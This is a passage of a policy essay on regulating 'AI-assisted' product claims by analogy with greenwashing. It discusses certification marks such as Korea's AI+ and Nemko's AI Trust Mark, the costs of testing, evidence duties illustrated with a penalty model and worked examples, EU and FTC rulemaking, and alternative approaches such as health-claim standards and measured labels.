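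NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) instead helps each organisation build an assessment for its own needs. That suits a hospital choosing software, but it gives shoppers no common figure for comparing products.

Common tests would be easiest to write for narrow functions that many products share. A laboratory could run AI washing modes on a fixed set of loads, or send robot vacuum cleaners around a floor with cables and socks on it. It could publish the kinds of objects it uses but keep their arrangement secret, as NIST does with its test data. NIST (2026) plans to publish each result with the model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric and the uncertainty, and this format would also suit a vacuum cleaner's results. A single test for "AI-assisted" in general is much less likely to work, since the term could mean help with anything a product does.

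Independent laboratories can remove the seller's influence over the test, but a certificate for a product that changes will go out of date. A 2026 report from a working group at Japan's AI Safety Institute, *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書*, concludes that one-off assessments of organisations, products or people aren't fully adequate for systems that keep changing. The group wants assessment to continue throughout an AI service's life. It also discusses a proposal from Microsoft and the accounting firm EY to combine certification of how a company manages its systems with certification of the systems themselves.

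The group used teams of people and machines as its test case, which is close to what "AI-assisted" describes. Its members considered assessing the service, the machine, the people, the team, the organisation and the interaction between people and machine. Some thought that separate assessments of the team and the interaction mattered little to end users, who care about the output. That makes sense for safety, the group's subject, but a buyer who has paid extra for the AI's share of the work has more reason to want that share assessed separately.

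### Certificates already in use

South Korea's Korean Standards Association already awards an AI+ certificate to AI products after software tests and an inspection. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics System Air Conditioner Obtains 'AI+ Certification' from Korea Standards Association*, the tests cover reliability, security and whether the functions suit their purpose, and the inspectors check how the company keeps improving quality. Samsung held 17 AI+ certificates for appliances such as refrigerators, washing machines and air conditioners in March 2026.

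Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics AI appliances win first AI Trust Mark in South Korea* describes another label, the AI Trust Mark from the Norwegian certifier Nemko. Nemko checks data governance, the transparency and accuracy of information, and cybersecurity, using criteria from the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. Samsung earned the mark for a service that monitors appliances remotely and predicts faults such as refrigerant leaks. Nemko Digital's *Samsung Earns Korea's First AI Trust Mark Certification* (2026) describes this as the first joint certification by Nemko and the Korean association.

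The British standards body BSI offers a scheme in Korean that starts with training and self-assessment (BSI, 2026). After BSI verifies the answers, the company gets a report, a maturity rating and a trust mark. One module covers AI performance, but the governance module examines eight controls inside the company.

These marks are useful evidence that somebody outside the company looked at the AI, and they would strongly support a presence claim. A buyer can't learn from the AI+ mark how many predicted leaks turn out to be real, or how much electricity the AI mode saves. A seller that puts the mark next to a claim of 20% energy savings still needs the washing test.

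Firms normally pay for their own certification audits, which gives certifiers a reason not to be too strict. The fees are also harder for small firms to afford. Asia Business Daily's *Kibo-Korea Standard Association Join Hands to Foster AI Sector* reports that the association planned to support lower audit fees for small AI firms seeking the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Kibo, a state-backed body that guarantees loans to technology firms, would recommend the firms.

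### The cost to small sellers

The usual reply to small sellers who object to the cost of testing is that stronger claims require more evidence, and the examples show roughly how the work grows. Describing the cooker's model takes a page. Two people labeling the same 1,000 emails, at a minute an email, need about 33 hours in total. The 80 washes take 160 hours at two hours each, nearly a week on one machine running nonstop. The larger writing trial takes about 500 hours of other people's time. Halving a margin of error also takes about four times as many tests.

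A small maker can therefore keep its costs down by claiming less or by sharing costs with other makers. Five makers that buy the same AI module could split the cost of one thorough test, and each could then run a short check on its own machine. Late standards make this harder because each firm has to work out for itself what a good test is. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which simplified documentation for smaller firms, attributes a heavier-than-expected compliance burden partly to delayed standards. It covers high-risk AI, not advertising, but a maker of AI washing machines with no agreed test faces the same difficulty.

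The reply works less well for a bare "AI-assisted" label. Beside a higher price, that label implies better rice, and the maker would need the taste test to support that claim. The maker would need only the page of description to support "A trained model adjusts the last ten minutes of heating", provided that nothing else on the carton promises better rice.

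## The argument from greenwashing, premise by premise

Lawyers and scholars often treat greenwashing as a model for AI claims. The law firm Daeryun Law calls the scrutiny of environmental claims "a template for how AI claims are now examined". In *'BrAInwashing'*, Schoff and Tryfonopoulos (2023) told Australian companies, months before Gensler's remark, that promoting AI carried risks as acute as those of greenwashing. In academic work, *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) treats greenwashing as the conceptual precursor of AI washing.

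The law firms are mostly making a forecast. They tell clients how regulators will probably test AI claims, which is different from arguing that regulators should use the greenwashing model, and they earn fees from clients who take the warning seriously. The argument for carrying the model over needs five premises:

1. AI labels, like green labels, sell an attribute that buyers cannot check.
2. The seller holds the evidence or can produce it.
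3. A regulator can fix what the words mean and what proof suffices.
4. An evidence duty with enforcement reduces false claims.
5. The gain exceeds the cost in true claims withheld, burdens on small firms and limits on speech.

Therefore, regulators should carry the greenwashing model over to AI labels.

Greenwashing enforcement combines evidence duties, wording rules, sweeps and penalties, so someone can accept part of the argument. A person who thinks sellers can produce evidence, but doubts that anyone can define "AI", would apply the evidence duties to AI labels but not the wording rules.

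### Whether buyers can check

In *Information Regulation (Incl. Regulation of Advertising)*, a survey of the economic literature, Rubin (1997) recommends that regulators leave alone the claims shoppers can check before they buy, and concentrate on expensive experience goods and especially on credence qualities. By this standard, much AI advertising needs no special attention. For example, someone who finds a dictation program useless will cancel the subscription after a month.

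The comparison also hides a difference in whether buyers experience the benefit themselves. Buyers value recycled plastic as an end, since the benefit goes to other people. The AI in a rice cooker is a means to better rice, which the owner eats. If the rice is good, it isn't obvious what the owner loses by never learning whether a trained model or a fixed programme cooked it.

The owner paid a 40,000 won premium for better rice than an ordinary cooker makes and may have lost that money, but has no ordinary cooker at home for comparison. Few households buy rice cookers often enough to punish a brand. Some buyers also care about the AI itself, for instance because a machine that learns their habits has to record them. The National Advertising Division (NAD), whose attorney Protzmann finds the parallels with greenwashing clear, describes AI claims as complex and hard for consumers to evaluate.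 NAD has an interest in this view, since it offers it while explaining why unclaimed class-action money is a suitable source of funds for its AI cases.

### Whether the seller has the evidence

A shop that sells a factory's cooker under its own brand may know as little about the cooker's software as its customers do, and a small company that builds an app on a licensed model may know as little about the model. The seller of a general-purpose product such as a chatbot also can't test every question customers will ask.

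The premise requires only that the seller *can* produce the evidence, and a duty to do so gives the shop a reason to ask the factory for it. The seller of the chatbot can test a sample of questions from one kind of customer and limit the claim to what the test supports. Sellers of recycled bottles often find it harder to produce evidence because they depend on their suppliers' records. The premise is therefore stronger for presence and role claims about AI than for many of the environmental claims that inspired the model.

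### Whether a regulator can fix the words and the proof

CMS's *Avoiding AI-washing*, guidance from an international law firm, finds no general answer to when AI advertising is misleading, partly because people don't share an understanding of the term "AI". The trademark practitioners Fernandes and colleagues start from the same fact and see no need for new provisions, though they expect courts and legislators to become more active. On this view, the general ban on misleading advertising can handle claims case by case, while a written definition of AI would soon be out of date. In a case CMS mentions that supports this view, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority criticised an advertisement for an image-editing app because it exaggerated what the app could do, which doesn't depend on what counts as AI.

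Environmental regulators did not define their hardest words either. The FTC never defined "sustainable", and the EU dealt with "eco-friendly" by making sellers say something more specific. A regulator could treat "AI-assisted" the same way. The statement "a trained model adjusts the last ten minutes of heating" is true or false whatever "AI" means. A definition would still be useful for a thermostat labeled only "AI-assisted", and the KFTC's draft guideline shows that a regulator can at least list what doesn't qualify.

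The premise is weaker on proof, because the environmental rules contain no finished standard of proof for AI regulators to copy. The EU and Canada both retreated from rules on how to prove a green claim, so regulators have to argue in each case about what counts as good evidence. AI regulators would have to set their own standards or wait for the technical standards now in draft.

It is also unclear who would write the rule. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would carry the general ban and the blacklist from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its new rules cover manipulative interfaces, influencers, personalisation, addictive design, pricing and contracts, but not AI claims.

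Under the proposal, the Commission could later add digital practices, but no others, to the blacklist without a new law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that this power should cover the whole blacklist. The Commission could then ban an unexplained "AI-assisted" label on a cardboard box, which would otherwise take a new law. Even the narrower power may be contentious. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that it raises the familiar question of which elements of a law are so essential that only the legislature may change them.

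### Whether the duty reduces false claims

Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, examined the FTC's programme of the early 1970s. They studied how much firms advertised, which media they chose, the wealth of media companies and the progress of new entrants. Their evidence suggested that the requirements had made advertising more credible. Rubin compares this result with a 1986 study by Higgins and McChesney, who found that the programme mainly raised the profits of large advertising agencies, and concludes that the question needs more research.

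Sauer and Leffler's favourable result has two limits. It concerns the credibility of advertising, and people may believe advertising more even if no fewer claims are false. The programme also combined a new legal definition of deception with more vigorous enforcement, so the study can't show what a duty would achieve without that enforcement. The greenwashing record doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it lacks before-and-after comparisons.

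Weak enforcement might even do harm. Rubin describes an experiment in which exaggerated "regular" prices influenced shoppers, possibly because they assumed that such prices were illegal and that the law was enforced. The experiment found no measurable financial injury, but Rubin thinks that a few well-publicised cases could lead buyers to drop their normal scepticism. In the earlier example, buyers who know that half of all "AI-assisted" cookers are ordinary will pay at most 20,000 won extra. If news of a fine convinces them that nine labels in ten are now true, they will pay up to 36,000. If half the labels are still false, they overpay by 16,000 won on average.

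The best reply concerns sellers who think their claims are probably true but haven't tested them. *Inducing Information Provision through Competition Policy* (Corts, 2009, preliminary draft) models a firm that thinks its product is probably good and can pay to find out. A fine for false claims has little effect on such a firm because it expects its claim to be true, but a penalty for untested claims has its full effect because the firm knows it hasn't tested.

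A simplified example shows the difference. A firm is 90% sure that its program is as accurate as its advertisement would claim. The claim would add 50 million won in profit, and a test would cost 20 million. The expected penalty for a false claim is 100 million won.

| What the firm does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Advertises without testing | 50 − (10% of 100) = 40 million won |
| Tests first and advertises only if the program passes | (90% of 50) − 20 = 25 million won |
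| Advertises without testing, with a further expected penalty of 30 million for having no test | 40 − 30 = 10 million won |

Without the evidence duty, the firm does better by guessing than by testing. The regulator could make it test by raising the penalty for false claims above 250 million won, but Corts shows that a penalty that large may push less confident firms into tests that aren't worth their cost to society. Corts gave expert evidence for Canada's competition commissioner in defence of the evidence duty. The model assumes that penalties already deter lying and that an investigator can verify both the product's quality and whether the firm tested it. The result is still useful for AI, where marketing departments are often sincerely optimistic, but it has little bearing on the outright frauds that make up much of the FTC's record.

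*The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation* (2026) simulates a whole market. Without regulation, AI washing spread quickly and drove out green innovation. Stricter oversight of firms' disclosures curbed AI washing, but a single measure had limited effect, and a combination of policies worked better. Because a simulation reflects the behaviour its designers build into it, this is weaker evidence than a study of real advertisements would be.

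### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

The answer depends heavily on which claims need proof. Suppose 100 small makers each sell 1,000 "AI-assisted" cookers, half of the labels are empty, and buyers pay 40,000 won extra for each cooker. The empty labels cost buyers 2 billion won, so an evidence duty that removes half of them saves buyers 1 billion. If proof means a page of technical description that costs 1 million won, the 50 honest makers spend 50 million in total. If it means a 50-million-won test, they spend 2.5 billion, and the duty costs more than it saves. The gain to society as a whole is smaller than 1 billion, because that sum is partly money that would otherwise have moved from buyers to sellers.

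Honest firms may still want the duty. *The political economy of truth-in-advertising regulation during the progressive era* finds the evidence more consistent with firms supporting early U.S. advertising laws to make their own advertising believable than to hamper competitors.

American policy since 2025 has been to ease burdens on AI firms. This counts mainly against new duties that apply only to AI, because the FTC continued to target deception about an AI's capabilities even when it withdrew the Rytr order to ease those burdens. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws in the United States and argues that conflicting state rules raise compliance costs and discourage small firms, but it accepts that states should enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm. Its objection would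 therefore apply to fifty state definitions of "AI-assisted" but not to a general evidence duty.

The free speech objection has become sharper since the FTC proposed its statement on AI accuracy. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the FTC proposed limits in 1978 on advertisements for sugary foods during children's television programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the plan, and Congress then curbed the agency.

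Both criticisms concern what an AI system tells its users, while an evidence duty concerns what the seller promises about the system. Noble and Tsukayama themselves want the FTC to return to protecting consumers. The distinction between a system's output and its seller's promises is clear for a rice cooker, but much less clear for a chatbot that its maker advertises as "unbiased". To judge the evidence for that claim, a regulator would have to decide which answers to political questions are neutral.

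Canadian firms have challenged the evidence duty on free-speech grounds. They argued that the ban on false claims already covers every harmful statement, so a duty to test first punishes only true ones. Corts describes two rulings. In 2006 the Competition Tribunal refused to apply the duty to the company Gestion Lebski because the government had offered essentially no evidence to justify the limit on speech. Two years later the government did offer evidence, and the Tribunal upheld the duty against a manufacturer, Imperial. A country that extends the duty to AI labels would therefore be wise to collect evidence of harm first.

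In the EU, the main parties have argued over the Digital Fairness Act rather than AI labels, but their arguments also apply to AI labels. Three retail associations, in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), asked legislators to enforce existing law, especially against sellers outside the EU, and predicted that the new rules would mostly burden "trustworthy retailers". Applied to AI labels, their argument supports sweeps and fines rather than new rules on wording. Two technology lobbies also objected. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, complains that the act duplicates existing rules, and a joint industry letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026) cites the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which had found the evidence for the reform insufficiently robust.

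BEUC, the European consumer organisation, takes the other side in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). It values the present directive as a safety net for all sectors but thinks it needs clearer limits. The retailers' point about foreign sellers is a problem for an evidence duty, because the duty achieves little against a seller that doesn't answer a regulator's letters. The regulator would then depend on the online marketplace to remove the advertisement.

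*AI-Generated Ads Should Be Exempt From EU Transparency Rules, Retail Association Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the same retail lobby, EuroCommerce, also asked the Commission to exempt AI-generated advertisements from the duty to disclose that they are AI-generated. Its members, which include Amazon, H&M and Ikea, could then use AI to make advertisements without saying so, but rules on misleading claims would still apply when they advertised the AI in a product.

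### Which greenwashing tools would transfer

| Tool | Use for AI labels | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before advertising | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Rule on claims about a part | Unchanged | Nothing in the rule, but no percentages |
| Stated baseline for comparisons | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Disclosure of who issued a seal | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Ban on selling a legal requirement as a special feature | Unchanged | Nothing; the EU's ban already covers all products |
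| Sweeps | New form | Officials would have to request technical documents |
| Ban on unexplained general words | New form | No exception for official excellence, since no official scale exists |
| Numerical threshold for a word | New form | A list of functions that do not count as AI |
| Rules on "free of" claims | New form | A rule for "no AI" and "human-made" |
| Life-cycle rule | New form | The whole task and the whole period of use |
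| Rules on promises about the future | New form | A delivery date for each missing feature |
| Prior verification | Little use | An update can outdate the approval |
| Rules on offsets | None | |

The rule on parts is a good test of whether greenwashing enforcement can guide the regulation of AI labels, because the rule applies to any kind of part. Like the FTC, regulators would need to consider a component's effect as well as its size. A tiny AI model may decide when a cooker stops heating, while a much larger one only suggests recipes. Regulators could check whether the advertised function changes when the AI model is removed. If it doesn't, the label describes a minor part.

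The life-cycle rule needs more work. For AI, the equivalent of a life cycle is usually a task. Suppose a writing program cuts drafting time from 30 minutes to 10, but the user then spends 20 minutes checking the text instead of 5. "Drafts three times as fast" is accurate, but the whole job still takes 30 minutes, down from 35. The rule would also have to cover time after the sale. If the maker shuts down the server that runs a cooker's model after three years, the owner is left with an ordinary cooker.

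The original life-cycle rule still applies when the claim about AI is environmental. Verfassungsblog's *Contesting Big Tech's AI Greenwashing* (2026) applies EU consumer law to technology companies that present AI as good for the environment, and notes that independent research has found many such claims unsupported or misleading. If a washing machine's "AI Wash" mode uses 12% less electricity at home but its model runs in a data centre, the household's meter doesn't record the electricity used there.

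Claims that a product is free of AI resemble environmental claims that a product is free of some substance. The FTC's Green Guides let a seller call a product free of a substance if only a harmless trace remains and nobody added it on purpose. They also warn that the claim may mislead if nobody associates the substance with that kind of product, and "AI-free honey" would fail for that reason. The rule on traces is harder to apply to a maker of handmade goods who schedules deliveries with a forecasting program, because the maker chose the program deliberately but buyers probably wouldn't mind it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla think regulators should also treat denying or playing down AI use as deception, so a rule that covered only exaggerated claims of AI use would not satisfy them.

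Seals are worth regulating early. EEB's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a statement from a federation of environmental groups, repeats the Commission's finding that almost half of the EU's 230 ecolabels had very weak verification or none. There are still few AI marks, so requiring each one to name its issuer and scope would be a small burden now, whereas the EU had to remove green leaf symbols that firms had printed for years.

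### Three rival models

Health claims are held to a stricter version of the evidence duty. Buyers usually can't tell whether a supplement worked, and the seller can run a trial, so the first two premises hold. Health claims are also easier to test than green claims, because medicine has settled methods for testing a treatment. The FTC has obtained large settlements over health claims. *Empirical Rationalization of Prior Substantiation Doctrine* (Cho and Kim, 2017) discusses its cases against Reebok and Skechers over shoes that supposedly toned muscles. Reebok agreed to pay $25 million in 2011 and Skechers $40 million in 2012, though both settled before the Supreme Court took away the FTC's most direct way to get refunds.

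The weakness of the health standard is the cost of trials. The Heritage Foundation argues that cereal advertisements about fibre started a round of competition that taught shoppers about nutrition, and a demand for trials might have prevented it. The standard therefore suits an app that checks moles much better than it suits a cooker. It also doesn't help with a label that says only "AI-assisted", which promises no particular benefit to test.

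With measured labels, by contrast, the regulator chooses a quantity and a way of measuring it, and every seller prints the result. Rubin's examples are the annual percentage rate for loans and the R-value for insulation, which measures how well a material resists heat flow. Such labels turn a credence attribute into one that shoppers can compare before they buy. Rubin is very sympathetic to the view that the government should regulate advertising only by setting measures of this kind and punishing fraud.

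An energy label would settle part of the washing machine dispute without mentioning AI. If the AI mode saves electricity under the official test, the consumption printed on the label falls, and buyers can ignore the word "AI". But this works only where one number measures what buyers want, and no such number exists for help with writing. A washing machine maker could also tune its AI model to the official test loads, as AI developers sometimes tune theirs to benchmarks.

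Private suits need no new rule and cost nothing to sellers who aren't sued. Their main weakness is that people sue where the losses are large. According to the National Law Review, a Stanford database recorded seven AI-related securities cases in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Investors can point to a fall in the share price, while the buyer of a cooker has lost too little to sue over. Private suits in the United States also lack the main advantage of the FTC's model, because public authorities enforce the duty to have evidence and private plaintiffs generally have to prove that a claim is false.

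Suits by consumer organisations could reduce both problems. CMS expects such organisations in Germany to start acting against AI washing on a larger scale, as they have against greenwashing. An organisation can sue over an advertisement that cost each buyer very little, and EU law lets the court demand the seller's evidence.
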